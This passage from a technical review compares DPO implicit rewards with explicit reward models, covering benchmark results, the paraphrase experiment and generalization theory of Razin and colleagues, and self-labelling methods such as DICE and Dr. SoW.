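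Lin and colleagues ran their matched Gemma-2B scorers on the same benchmark and found a much smaller difference. Averaged over the three training sets, the implicit reward scored 61.8 and the explicit model 64.8. The implicit reward scored higher after training on Arena (60.1 against 56.3), mostly because of the reasoning pairs, but lower after training on HH (61.6 against 68.5). On easy chat pairs, the HH-trained implicit reward scored 65.6% and the explicit model 89.3%.

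### Why leaderboard gaps are weaker evidence

Besides computing scores differently, released models have different base models and training data, and developers built most DPO models to write answers and most explicit reward models to judge them. Any of these other differences can change a benchmark result by more than the 3 points that Lin and colleagues found.

Training data can make a large difference to how well a DPO model judges responses. The DPO models Zephyr-7B-alpha and Zephyr-7B-beta differ only in how their developers filtered UltraFeedback, but alpha scored 74.3 on the safety section of *RewardBench* and beta scored 61.0.

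Explicit reward models vary just as much. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained 120 of them under controlled conditions for *RewardBench 2*. With Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct as the base, the best model trained on one preference collection averaged 63.7 on their new benchmark, and adding a second collection raised that to 73.3. With the same training data, starting from the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B instead of the plain base model raised the average from 64.9 to 72.8.

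*RewardBench 2* is a harder test than its predecessor. For most prompts the scorer must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing gives 25% instead of 50%. The responses come from 20 models and from people. The benchmark paper gives no results for implicit rewards. The rows labelled "Tulu 8B DPO" are explicit reward models trained from the DPO model's weights, though they are easy to mistake for implicit rewards. The best of them averaged 68.7, against 68.2 for the best trained from the same model before DPO. DPO therefore made little difference to the model's value as a starting point for an explicit reward model, but this comparison doesn't measure how well the DPO model's own log-ratios rank responses.

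Explicit models' scores also depend partly on which model wrote a response. Malik and colleagues had many explicit models rank answers by eight language models to 977 prompts. They compared how each group of scorers ranked a given model's answers with how the other groups ranked them, so they didn't need to know how good the answers really were. Scorers built on Llama, Qwen or Tulu each ranked answers from their own family slightly higher than the other scorers did. The effect was statistically significant and persisted when the team separated the scorers by training data. A comparison with explicit models therefore shows whether implicit rewards do worse than a common alternative that is itself sensitive to which model wrote the response.

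A high benchmark score also predicts results in best-of-16 sampling better than in reinforcement learning. Among 113 explicit models, scores on *RewardBench 2* correlated at 0.87 with best-of-16 results. The paper also used 17 explicit models for reinforcement learning on Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on a set of tasks beforehand. The scorer with the best best-of-16 results of the 17 had a benchmark score of 72.9, but training with it raised Tulu's average only to 54.5. That scorer was built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is from a different model family. A scorer built on Tulu itself had a benchmark score of only 49.8 but raised the average to 60.2.

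*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already reported that, among top reward models, higher scores on the original *RewardBench* correlated with worse results after reinforcement learning.

### Fitting the response to the request

*RMGAP*, published in May 2026, tests whether a scorer can adjust to what a user asks for. Each test item has four responses to the same basic task in clearly different styles, such as terse and formal or chatty and long. The responses come from seven recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini. For each response, a language model wrote a more specific prompt for which that response is the best of the four. In an item about armed robbery, a request for a legal definition suits the terse response, and a request to explain the crime at a workshop for teenagers suits the chatty one.

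The benchmark has two main measures. Pairwise accuracy is how often a scorer gives the response that suits the prompt a higher score than an alternative. Best-of-N accuracy is how often that response scores higher than all three alternatives, so guessing gives 25%, compared with 50% for pairwise accuracy.

| Scorer | Kind | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-N accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Explicit | 69.97 | 49.16 |
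| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | Explicit | 62.68 | 39.26 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO | Implicit | 55.38 | 31.07 |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | Implicit | 54.48 | 29.91 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Explicit | 50.01 | 25.15 |

Both implicit rewards did only slightly better than guessing. The two Tulu models offer the most informative comparison because they share the same underlying network. On pairwise accuracy, the best explicit model beat the Tulu DPO model by 14.6 points, while the Tulu explicit model beat the Tulu DPO model by 7.3. Comparing models with the same network therefore removes about half of the gap, and roughly the same is true for best-of-N accuracy. The remaining 7.3 points could still partly reflect differences in training.

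Results for RM-Mistral-7B, an explicit reward model, show why a single benchmark is not enough to judge a model. It scored 79.3 on *RewardBench*, well above Zephyr-7B-beta's 71.8, but on *RMGAP* it did no better than guessing and scored below Zephyr.

The benchmark is also unusual in that all four responses are meant to be good, and the right one depends on the tone and detail that the prompt calls for. Tulu and Zephyr learned mostly from general preferences, which may partly explain why they struggled. The models that wrote the responses were much newer than either, but the benchmark has no matching set of responses from older or more familiar models, so it cannot separate the effect of response shift from the difficulty of the task.

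### Confidence when the wording changes

A scorer's ranking accuracy can stay the same while the margin between its scores shrinks. In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured that margin by converting each pair's score gap into the Bradley-Terry probability that the preferred response wins. They used this probability as the scorer's confidence and compared it before and after ten changes to the text. Five added noise to the prompt, such as typing errors or an irrelevant web link. The other five altered the responses by replacing words with synonyms, lengthening the text, adding headings and lists, translating it, or both translating and restructuring it. For each change, they divided the average loss of confidence by the standard deviation of the losses and tested whether the loss was larger than chance would produce.

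On chat pairs, two DPO models were at opposite extremes among the 26 scorers tested. Tulu 2 DPO 13B had no significant loss of confidence under any of the ten changes, a result only three other scorers matched. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct withstood noise in the prompt but lost confidence under all five changes to the responses. Its loss from added structure, 0.91 standard deviations, was the largest in the chat comparison.

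Most explicit models lost confidence when synonyms or translation changed the wording, so these results do not support a simple rule that implicit rewards are fragile and explicit ones robust. However, a scorer that starts with low confidence has little to lose, so Tulu's stable confidence does not prove that it ranked the pairs well. The audit also included too few DPO models to show which of the two is more typical.

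### When the reference model is missing

An implicit reward needs a reference model, which developers do not always release or identify. When no reference is available, Zang and colleagues set π_ref(y|x) to 1 for every response, which ranks responses by the tuned model's log-probability alone.

This changes what the score measures. The definition of the implicit reward r can be rearranged as

log π(y|x) = log π_ref(y|x) + r(x, y)/β

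The raw log-probability is therefore the rescaled implicit reward plus the reference model's log-probability, and the second term can easily outweigh the first. In the worked example with responses A and B, tuning favoured A by 2.5 units of log-probability, but the reference model favoured B by 14.5, so B's raw log-probability is higher by 12.

Much of what the reference model corrects for has little to do with quality. Every extra token normally lowers a response's log-probability, so using log-probability alone as the score penalizes length. It also penalizes phrasing that is improbable under the model, which counts against good answers from other models. Much of this effect cancels in the ratio of the tuned model's probability to the reference model's, since the same phrasing tends to be improbable under both.

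When Lambert and colleagues dropped the reference model, overall scores fell mainly because of two sections of their benchmark. All 14 DPO models got worse on safety pairs, by 10 to 49 points, and on hard chat pairs, by 10 to 31 points. On reasoning, the changes ranged from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 13.7. Many reasoning pairs contain two nearly identical pieces of code, one with a bug. Their length and style are almost the same, so the raw probabilities mainly compare the correct token with the faulty one.

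A raw score can also beat an implicit reward when the task suits it. *RMGAP* includes a method that adds up a model's token log-probabilities, weighting each token 0.93 times as much as the one before. By the 50th token the weight is below 3%, so the length of a long response hardly matters. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this method reached 61.3% pairwise accuracy, about 6 points more than the implicit reward of Tulu 3 8B DPO. The two results come from different models, so the method may not explain the whole gap. But the benchmark tests which response fits the prompt, and an ordinary language model's probabilities already contain much of that information. An implicit reward divides these probabilities by a reference model's, which removes whatever part of the information the reference shares.

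## The paraphrase experiment and the role of specific tokens

An implicit reward can rank every response in its training data correctly and still rank paraphrases of those responses backwards. Razin and colleagues showed this in a small controlled test, part of their study of why implicit and explicit reward models generalize differently even when they start from the same language model and are trained on the same pairs.

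The prompts came from Persona, a dataset of statements that a language model can agree or disagree with. The preferred response always agreed with the statement, and the rejected one always disagreed. The team wrote four responses of each kind for training and two paraphrases of each kind for testing. Some of them were:

| | Agrees (preferred) | Disagrees (rejected) |
|---|---|---|
| Training | "A truthful reply is yes" | "Considering the statement, I say no" |
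| Training | "In my view, the answer is sure" | "My judgement: never" |
| Paraphrase | "My response would be certainly" | "I lean toward not really" |
| Paraphrase | "My response would be absolutely" | "I lean toward nope" |

The experiment used four models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to train explicit reward models and implicit rewards on 80 prompts, then tested both on those prompts and 40 new ones. Both ranked all the original responses correctly, even on the new prompts. On the paraphrases, the explicit reward models were still 100% accurate, but the implicit rewards' accuracy fell to 2.2% on the training prompts and 1.9% on the new ones.

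A scorer with no information about the paraphrases would get about 50%. At 2%, the implicit rewards were higher for the disagreeing paraphrase almost every time. Training had therefore reversed the ranking of the paraphrases. Other values of β and the learning rate gave similar results.

### What one training step does

A language model converts the text so far into a list of numbers, called a hidden representation. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar representations. An explicit reward model scores a response by applying one set of weights to the representation of the whole text. An implicit reward comes from the model's next-token predictions, which use a separate set of weights for each token in the vocabulary.

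Razin and colleagues calculated how one training step on a pair, with y⁺ preferred to y⁻, changes the score of some other response ȳ. They assumed that the representations stay fixed and only the final weights change. For an explicit model, the change is

η · g · [h(ȳ)·h(y⁺) − h(ȳ)·h(y⁻)]

Here η is the learning rate and h(y) is the representation of the prompt followed by response y. The factor g lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the scorer ranks the training pair wrongly. The products of representations measure similarity, so the score of ȳ rises if ȳ is more similar to the preferred response than to the rejected one, whatever words it uses.

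For an implicit reward, the change is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from ȳ and one from a training response. Each pair contributes the similarity of the two contexts in which the tokens appear, multiplied by a coefficient:

ρ = s − p₁ − p₂ + o

The term s is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. The term p₁ is the probability of ȳ's token in the training token's context, and p₂ is the probability of the training token in ȳ's context. The last term, o, measures how much the two contexts' next-token probabilities overlap. Pairs involving the preferred response add to ȳ's score, and pairs involving the rejected response subtract from it.

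ρ is positive when the tokens match but can be negative when they differ, especially if each token would be a likely choice in the other's place. Synonyms often meet that condition, so raising the score of a preferred response can lower the score of its paraphrase.

For example, suppose the answer is a single word, the model considers only four words, and the training pair prefers "yes" to "no". The changes below are in units of η · g · β² times the squared length of the representation.

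| Word | Starting probability | ρ with "yes" | ρ with "no" | Change in implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.3 | +0.8 |
| sure | 0.3 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| no | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.9 | −1.2 |
| nope | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.0 | −0.2 |

The step makes "yes" more likely, and because probabilities must add up to 1, "sure" and "nope" both become less likely. They fall by the same amount, so the step does not raise the score of "sure" relative to "nope". An explicit model would learn to score "sure" above "nope" from the same step, provided that it represents "sure" as closer to "yes" and "nope" as closer to "no".

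### Accuracy on tokens that never appeared in training

The tie between "sure" and "nope" is an instance of a theorem by Razin and colleagues. The theorem assumes that the representations stay fixed, every training response is one token long, and both kinds of scorer can fit the training pairs perfectly. The test responses are also single tokens, none of which appeared as a response in training. With a small enough learning rate, both scorers eventually rank all the training pairs correctly. But the implicit reward's accuracy on the test pairs stays at exactly 50% throughout training, however well the representations capture meaning.

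In the proof, each token has its own weights, and training changes only the weights of tokens that appear in the training responses. The ratio between the probabilities of two unseen tokens therefore stays the same. Because the reference model is the model before training, the two tokens have equal implicit rewards, and a tie counts as half correct.

The explicit model uses the same set of weights for every response. As training continues, those weights approach the direction that separates preferred from rejected training responses by the widest margin. The theorem guarantees that the explicit model will eventually rank correctly every test pair that this direction ranks correctly. In the Persona test, the direction correctly ranked all the paraphrased pairs with instruction-tuned models and about 97% with base models, which matches the explicit models' success.

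Neither of the theorem's main assumptions holds for real scorers. Training normally changes the whole network, and responses contain many tokens, most of them common words. Another model's answer uses largely the same vocabulary in different combinations, so the theorem does not predict that an implicit reward will score 50% on it. Razin and colleagues also cite a more favourable result by Im and Li, who proved under similar conditions that implicit rewards can generalize well to new prompts when the responses stay the same. The Persona scorers also generalized well to new prompts with the same responses.

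The theorem predicts a tie, so it does not explain why the Persona accuracy fell to 2%. Shared words may be part of the reason. Two of the four rejected training responses begin with "My", and so do both agreeing paraphrases. Training lowers the probability of opening with "My", which lowers the implicit rewards of the agreeing paraphrases. Both disagreeing paraphrases begin with "I", which does not open any training response. Other paraphrases might therefore have given an accuracy nearer 50%, or above it. The test proves that a complete reversal is possible, but two paraphrases on each side are too few to show how common reversals are.

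### Six models on chat and mathematics

Razin and colleagues then ran a more realistic comparison with six instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters each. They trained every part of each network on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs, using three random seeds.

To create token-level shifts, the team had GPT-4.1 rewrite both responses in each of 200 held-out pairs, using as few of the original words as possible. GPT-4.1 also translated the originals into French and Spanish. The team checked 40 of the paraphrases by hand and found one that changed the meaning. For domain shifts, they used mathematics and code pairs from *RewardBench* and pairs from RewardMATH, a dataset of correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems.

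| Test pairs | Kind of shift | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | None | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | Token-level | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| UltraFeedback, French | Token-level | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | Token-level | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| *RewardBench* mathematics | Domain | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| RewardMATH | Domain | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| *RewardBench* code | Domain | 75.4% | 83.0% |

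On average, the explicit models scored 66.5% under token-level shift and the implicit rewards scored 60.2%. Under domain shift, the implicit rewards scored higher, at 72.0% compared with 62.1% for the explicit models. The explicit model scored higher in all 18 comparisons on the original UltraFeedback pairs and all 18 on the paraphrases.

Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit rewards are less robust to token-level shifts than explicit models are. The implicit rewards were less accurate after the wording changed, but they did not lose more accuracy than the explicit models. Paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of both kinds by between 6 and 7 points, while translation lowered it by 9 to 11 points for the explicit models and only about 3 for the implicit rewards. The implicit rewards were already 10.6 points behind on the original pairs, and that gap shrank to 6.3 points under token-level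 shift.

The team attributes the initial gap to a mild token-level shift even in the original test pairs, which resemble the training pairs in meaning but use different words. That would explain the initial gap, but not the results on translations. The implicit rewards did better on French text than on English paraphrases, even though French shares far fewer tokens with the English training data. Translation may preserve surface features such as length, layout, names and numbers, which a rewrite designed to avoid the original wording is more likely to change.

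The contrast was much sharper when Razin and colleagues trained the scorers on 1,000 RewardMATH pairs. Both kinds of scorer got about 97% of held-out RewardMATH pairs right, but on the RewardBench mathematics pairs, the explicit models scored 98.8% and the implicit rewards 51.5%. They classify this as a token-level shift because the subject is the same. However, the test is less controlled than paraphrasing because the problems and the writers of the solutions may differ too. The explicit models also did better on RewardBench than on their own held-out pairs. They may have learned a cue that the two datasets share, such as a difference in style between correct and incorrect solutions, instead of learning to check the mathematics.

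The differences between the two kinds of scorer leave room for other explanations, and the team tested three on UltraFeedback:

- An implicit reward uses the representations at every token, while an explicit model uses only the last one. An explicit model that averaged all of them showed the same pattern as before.
- An implicit reward subtracts the reference model's log-probability. Removing the reference model did not change the pattern either.
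- The explicit model has an added output layer. The team replaced it with a question asking whether the answer was correct, and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. These scorers reached 71.4% on the original pairs, 66.6% under token-level shift and 61.6% under domain shift, close to the ordinary explicit models.

The last result is the most informative because it shows that a score can be based on token probabilities without being fragile. An implicit reward differs in that it uses the probabilities of the response's own tokens.

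*Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) suggests another source of error when systems use each token's implicit reward separately. They have to divide the credit for one final outcome among many tokens, which makes the individual scores noisy. Adding the scores over a whole response, as ranking tests do, may average out some of that noise.

### The reversal on mathematics and code

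Under domain shift, the implicit rewards did better only on the two *RewardBench* sets, and the scorers tied on RewardMATH. Much of the gap on the mathematics pairs arose because the explicit models, after training on chat, did little better than guessing. Their results also varied more between seeds on these pairs than on any other set.

On code, both kinds of scorer did well, and sensitivity to specific tokens may have helped the implicit reward. Many of these pairs differ only by a bug, so the tokens before it contribute equally to both implicit rewards, and the comparison depends only on the tokens from that point on. An explicit model has to detect the same bug from the representations of two nearly identical texts. This would also explain why, after training on RewardMATH, the implicit rewards scored 74.0% on code and the explicit models 60.4%. Razin and colleagues leave the cause of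 the reversal open, and nobody has tested this explanation directly.

The reversal does not appear consistently in other experiments. In 2024, Lin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on UltraFeedback and tested both kinds of reward on the *RewardBench* reasoning pairs, which also cover mathematics and code. The explicit model ranked 83.0% of the pairs correctly and the implicit reward 71.7%. The explicit model was also more accurate after training on Anthropic's HH data (70.3% to 65.0%), but the implicit reward was more accurate after training on Arena (73.6% to 62.0%). The two UltraFeedback results could differ because Lin and colleagues used more data, about 100,000 pairs. With only 2,000 chat pairs, an explicit model may not learn much that applies to mathematics.

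Implicit rewards also did not keep their advantage on every new subject. Scorers trained on RewardMATH did slightly worse than guessing on UltraFeedback and its variants, with accuracies of 47% to 49% for the explicit models and 43% to 48% for the implicit rewards. The evidence therefore supports using implicit rewards on some pairs outside the training domain, particularly code pairs that differ in a few tokens, but it does not support a general rule that they handle new subjects better.

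### Reward margins

Razin and colleagues also measured how far apart each scorer placed the two responses in a pair. Because the scorers use different scales, they divided the absolute difference between the two scores by the standard deviation of all scores on that test set. With UltraFeedback training, this normalized margin averaged 1.01 for explicit models and 0.81 for implicit rewards on the original pairs. It was also larger for explicit models under token-level shift (0.98 against 0.76) and domain shift (0.81 against 0.73).

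The margins between scores matter when the scores are used to train a model. If a scorer gives nearly the same score to every response a student model writes, reinforcement learning is slow. Earlier work by some of the same researchers proved this for policy-gradient methods, which make responses more or less likely according to their scores. Judged by its margins, an implicit reward could be a worse training signal than its ranking accuracy suggests.

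However, a large margin is useful only if the ranking is right, and an absolute difference can be large even when the ranking is wrong. On the *RewardBench* mathematics pairs, the explicit models trained on chat had an average margin of 1.09, larger than on the original UltraFeedback pairs, but they ranked only 51.3% of the pairs correctly. Training on such a score would change the student quickly, but often in the wrong direction.

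### The argument that judging requires learning to write

A rival explanation is that an implicit reward might need more data than an explicit reward model, which only has to learn to check answers. The model behind an implicit reward also writes responses, so it might have to learn to produce answers too, which is harder than checking them in many tasks.

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) develop this idea to explain why training with a separate reward model often produces better language models than DPO. They prove that the two methods give equally good results under ideal conditions, when the reward model and the language model can express the same set of rewards. But when they trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, using the same starting checkpoint and data for both methods, the one with a separate reward model consistently did better.

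On held-out pairs, the explicit model did best, a score based on log-probabilities without a reference model came next, and DPO's implicit reward came last. The team also used each scorer to select summaries by best-of-N sampling. As N grew, the scorers' win rates came to follow the same order.

Their explanation relies on neural networks' tendency to learn simple rules from fewer examples than complicated ones. A rule for judging finished summaries may be simple. To express the same rule through next-token probabilities, a model has to know at every word which choices can still lead to a good summary. In reinforcement learning, the function that holds this information is a Q-function. For each possible next token, it combines the rewards of all the complete responses that could follow:

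Q(next token) = log of the sum of exp(r) over all completions

Swamy and colleagues argue that DPO has to learn the Q-function directly from preferences, while an explicit reward model learns only the reward, r, and leaves the step from r to the Q-function to a later stage of training. That step requires solving the whole problem of generating text.

They tested the idea by changing the task so that writing was no longer harder than judging. In one test, the model wrote summaries of only two words. In another, the score was ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a human-written summary's wording appears in the same order in the model's summary. Judging by ROUGE-L requires knowing the human summary, and a model that knew it could write a summary by copying it. In both tests, further training on an explicit model's rankings improved the DPO model by about one percentage point or not at all, whereas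 it had helped in all their earlier experiments.

Razin and colleagues reply that an implicit reward can judge answers well even if its model can't write a correct one. In their proof, they take a reference model, multiply the probability of every correct response by e^(δ/β), and rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. Every correct response then scores exactly δ higher than every incorrect one, so ranking accuracy is perfect. But the total probability of a correct response grows by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). If δ equals β, a model that wrote a correct answer once in a billion attempts would still need hundreds of millions of attempts to write one.

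The proof shows that such a model exists but doesn't show that training will find it. The limit on writing ability is also weak when β is small. With β = 0.01, a margin of 1 allows the probability of correct responses to grow by a factor of up to e^100.

Razin and colleagues therefore tested the claim on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a route is easy, but no known method finds one quickly in every large network. They trained Pythia-1B on 1,000 ten-point networks, each with one valid and one invalid route. On 200 new networks, the implicit reward ranked 99.3% of pairs correctly and the explicit model 98.0%. They also sampled one route per network from the model behind the implicit reward, and none of the 1,200 routes was valid.

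This is good evidence that a model need not write well for its implicit reward to judge well. It is weaker evidence about how many examples a model needs to learn to judge, which is central to Swamy and colleagues' argument. The task may also suit a score based on individual tokens, because a single step between unconnected points makes a route invalid. The faults in a summary are rarely so easy to locate.

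The two groups also partly explain different results. Swamy and colleagues mainly compare the language models that each method produces. Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of writing may explain those differences, but dispute that it explains ranking accuracy. The reversal on code supports Razin and colleagues, because the implicit rewards did better there even though checking code is often easier than writing it. The ROUGE-L result fits both accounts. ROUGE-L depends on exact wording, so sensitivity to specific tokens should do less harm on that task than on ordinary summaries.

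### Why the 2024 comparison found no gap on familiar data

In 2024, Lin and colleagues found that explicit and implicit reward models were about equally accurate on familiar data, while Razin and colleagues found a gap of 10.6 points. The difference between these results is smaller than it looks, because Lin and colleagues averaged over three training sets. On UltraFeedback alone, the explicit model led by 2.7 points with Gemma-2B and by 2.6 with Gemma-7B, and the two tied with Mistral-7B. On HH and Arena, the implicit reward did better in three of the six combinations of model and dataset, by as much as 3.6 points with Gemma-7B on HH.

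Most of the remaining difference probably comes from how the two teams trained their scorers. Lin and colleagues chose the learning rate and number of passes through the data separately for each kind of scorer, whereas Razin and colleagues used the same learning rate and five passes for both. But Razin's team also tried other learning rates and values of β with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the pattern remained.

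The size of the training set may matter more. After five passes through 2,000 pairs, both kinds of scorer ranked over 99% of the training pairs correctly, but the implicit rewards ranked only 64.6% of new pairs correctly. A scorer that depends on specific tokens can fit a small dataset by learning which phrases appear in the preferred responses, and many of those phrases will not recur in the test pairs. A set of 100,000 pairs covers many more ways of wording an answer, so fewer test responses would have unfamiliar wording.

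If this is right, the gap should shrink as the training set grows. No experiment has measured ranking accuracy at different training set sizes. Swamy and colleagues did vary the amount of data, but they compared the summaries that the trained models wrote, and the advantage of the two-stage method stayed at 10 to 12 points. They also found that the explicit model did better on held-out Reddit summaries, for which far more than 2,000 pairs are available, so a shortage of data probably isn't the whole explanation.

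### Predictions for text in another model's style

If an implicit reward depends on specific tokens, its accuracy on another model's text should depend on how closely the wording resembles the training responses, not on which model wrote it. Accuracy should also depend on how the models are paired. When both answers come from the same unfamiliar model, they share much of their phrasing, so errors caused by its style should partly cancel. The scorer would then have less useful information, and its accuracy would move towards 50%. When the answers come from two different models, the scorer may give a higher reward to the answer whose phrasing is closer to that of the preferred training responses, even if that answer is worse. This error is more serious for anyone comparing models or filtering a mixed dataset, because it consistently favours the same model and does not average out over many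 pairs.

The paraphrased UltraFeedback pairs are the closest existing test of a change in style alone. GPT-4.1, a model absent from the training data, rewrote every response in its own wording while keeping the content much the same. The implicit rewards' accuracy fell from 64.6% to 57.9%, a much smaller change than the reversal in the Persona test. Some of that drop may be unrelated to specific tokens, because rewriting can make a clumsy answer as fluent as a good one and so remove a real difference in quality. The explicit models' accuracy also fell by almost as much.

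Because GPT-4.1 rewrote both answers in each pair, this test cannot reveal a bias towards one writer's style. A direct test would rewrite only the better answer, then only the worse one, and measure how often the ranking changed. *RMGAP* does compare answers in different styles, and the implicit reward of Tulu 3 8B DPO did little better than guessing on it. But style is part of what makes an answer right in *RMGAP*, so it is hard to tell a preference for familiar wording from a failure to follow the prompt.

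## Labelling preference data with a log-probability ratio

Developers can use an implicit reward to label new preference data without human annotators or a larger model. If the score depends on familiar wording, it should work best on responses that the tuned model wrote. Of two projects that tested this kind of labelling, DICE has a DPO model label its own responses, while Dr. SoW uses two published models to label a third model's responses.

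### A model that labels its own responses

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, started from two models that had already gone through DPO on UltraFeedback, Zephyr-7B-beta and Llama-3-8B-DPO. Each round of DICE has five steps:

1. The current model writes 16 responses to each prompt.
2. Each response y gets the score β · log(π_current(y|x)/π_previous(y|x)) − α · (length of y in characters). In the first round, π_previous is the reference model from the original DPO training. After that, it is the model from one round earlier.
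3. The response with the highest score becomes the preferred one, and the response with the lowest score becomes the rejected one.
4. Pairs from the original UltraFeedback data make up a fraction γ of the new training set.
5. The current model trains on this set with DPO, serving as its own reference model.

The length penalty in step 2 turned out to be essential. Without it, the preferred responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. Chen and colleagues set α to the value that brought this average as close to zero as possible, which requires no information about quality. With Zephyr, α = 0.023 reduced the difference to −21 characters. They then tried different penalties for one round of training, without any original data:

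| Length penalty α | Length-adjusted win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.69% | 10.71% | |
| 0 | 13.32% | 15.37% | 2,570 |
| 0.023 | 18.88% | 19.31% | 2,109 |
| 0.046 | 14.40% | 9.08% | 876 |

The win rates come from AlpacaEval 2, which uses GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Without the length penalty, the raw win rate rose by almost 5 points but the length-adjusted rate rose by only 0.6, so nearly all of the apparent gain came from longer answers. Lin and colleagues' implicit scorer had added a similarly small amount, about 1 point, to Gemma-2B. With the penalty, the adjusted rate rose by more than 6 points, so the score did reflect quality once length no longer dominated it.

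Mixing in original data helped less. Zephyr did best when half the data was original, which raised its best win rate from 18.9% with no original data to 20.7%. Llama did best with a tenth, which raised its best win rate from 26.9% to 27.6%.

### Two rounds of gains, then a fall

With both corrections in place, the length-adjusted win rates were:

| Model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
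| Zephyr-7B-beta | 12.69% | 19.03% | 20.71% | 14.02% |
| Llama-3-8B-DPO | 18.20% | 25.08% | 27.55% | 20.61% |

The third round reversed most of the improvement. Chen and colleagues suspect that reusing the same prompts in every round contributed. The decline is not specific to implicit rewards. When the model instead graded its own responses in words, on a scale from 0 to 5, results also fell in the third round, from 21.8% to 16.9% with Llama.

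Some of the gain probably came from training on fresh responses, regardless of how they were labelled. When Zephyr instead kept training on the original pairs, its win rate rose to 13.4% and then fell to 5.0%. But the labels mattered too, since the self-grading version also used fresh responses and reached only 15.4% in the first round, compared with 19.0% for DICE.

The score was much less useful as a direct target for reinforcement learning. When Zephyr was trained to raise the score with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, its adjusted win rate rose by only 0.6 points and its raw win rate fell. Chen and colleagues did little tuning of this version.

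They also measured how accurately each scorer ranked Zephyr's own responses, using GPT-4o's preferences as the standard. On 500 pairs, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time. An explicit reward model with the same starting model and training data agreed 62.4% of the time, and another explicit model, trained on 555,000 pairs, agreed 65.6% of the time. Explicit reward models usually rank more accurately than implicit rewards. The reversal here fits the idea that an implicit reward is most accurate on familiar wording.

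However, the comparison may favour the implicit reward. The pairs came from the first-round training set, so the implicit reward had apparently already scored them as the best and worst of 16. Any scorer tends to be more accurate on pairs it scores far apart. Each figure also has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the lead over the larger explicit model could be chance.

*Spread Preference Annotation* (2024) describes a method closely related to DICE. It trains a model with DPO on a small set of human preferences, then uses the model to label its own new responses.

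### Labels from two published models

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Dr. SoW*, dropped the requirement that the two models in the ratio be a DPO model and its reference. Their score is

log(π_strong(y|x)/π_weak(y|x))

where both models come from the same family and the strong one better matches human preferences. The name stands for "density ratio of strong over weak". Their strong-over-weak hypothesis is that the score improves as the gap between the two models widens. They measured the gap with ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, and the quality of the score with *RewardBench*.

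Across 221 pairings, accuracy correlated strongly with the gap in quality between the two models, and it was close to 50% when they were about equally good. The best denominator was usually a weak model, such as a base model or one trained only on example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). With one of these in the denominator, nearly any preference-tuned model worked in the numerator, including those tuned with methods other than DPO.

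The correlation is less informative than one would expect from 221 pairings. These are every ordered pair within a set of 11 Mistral models and within a set of 10 Llama models, including each model paired with itself. A model paired with itself scores every response zero, and swapping two models reverses every ranking, so a pairing that is right 70% of the time is right 30% of the time in reverse. Only 100 pairings are therefore distinct. If the stronger model works better in the numerator, the reversed pairings produce a correlation even when the size of the gap in strength makes no difference.

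Meta's own Llama-3-8B-Instruct was an exception. It had the highest ArenaHard score of the Llama models but did not give a correspondingly good signal. Xu and colleagues suggest that its high score came from more intensive supervised training rather than closer agreement with human preferences.

### How the ordinary DPO pair compared

Xu and colleagues compared denominators using the models from DICE's first two rounds and their predecessors. Dividing each model's probability by the base model's consistently gave higher accuracy than dividing it by that of the previous round's model, which the standard theory recommends.

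A simple identity helps to explain this. Log-ratios along a chain of models add up:

log(π_DPO/π_base) = log(π_DPO/π_SFT) + log(π_SFT/π_base)

Using an earlier model in the denominator therefore adds whatever the model learned in the intervening stages. After several rounds of DPO, this combines the preferences from all the rounds, while the ordinary implicit reward uses only those from the latest.

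The added stage can also make the score worse. Another test used two published Mistral-7B models, a DPO model called Nous-Hermes-2 and the SFT model it came from, OpenHermes-2.5. Their accuracies on *RewardBench* were:

| Ratio | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO over SFT | 92.2% | 60.5% | 82.4% | 73.8% |
| SFT over base | 79.6% | 65.6% | 52.8% | 70.0% |
| DPO over base | 89.9% | 65.6% | 62.8% | 71.9% |

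Here the ordinary DPO pair did better overall than the wider pair, mainly because of its results on safety. Supervised training had taught the model almost nothing about which safety responses people prefer, so including that stage mostly added noise. Including it did help on hard chat pairs.

The choice of reference model can change accuracy as much as the choice of tuned model. An earlier model from the same training chain is a safer substitute than the mismatched reference that Lambert and colleagues tried, but going further back in the chain helps only if the extra training taught the tuned model something relevant.

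This may also help explain why DICE stopped improving. In the third round, its scorer divides the second-round model's probability for a response by the first-round model's. For Zephyr, these models scored 16.7 and 15.5 on ArenaHard, and under the strong-over-weak hypothesis such a small gap should produce noisy labels. But Llama's gap was larger, at 5.3 points, and its win rate fell as far as Zephyr's, so this is at most part of the explanation. Keeping the original SFT model in the denominator in every round would test whether the small gap contributed.

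### Adding criteria to the prompt

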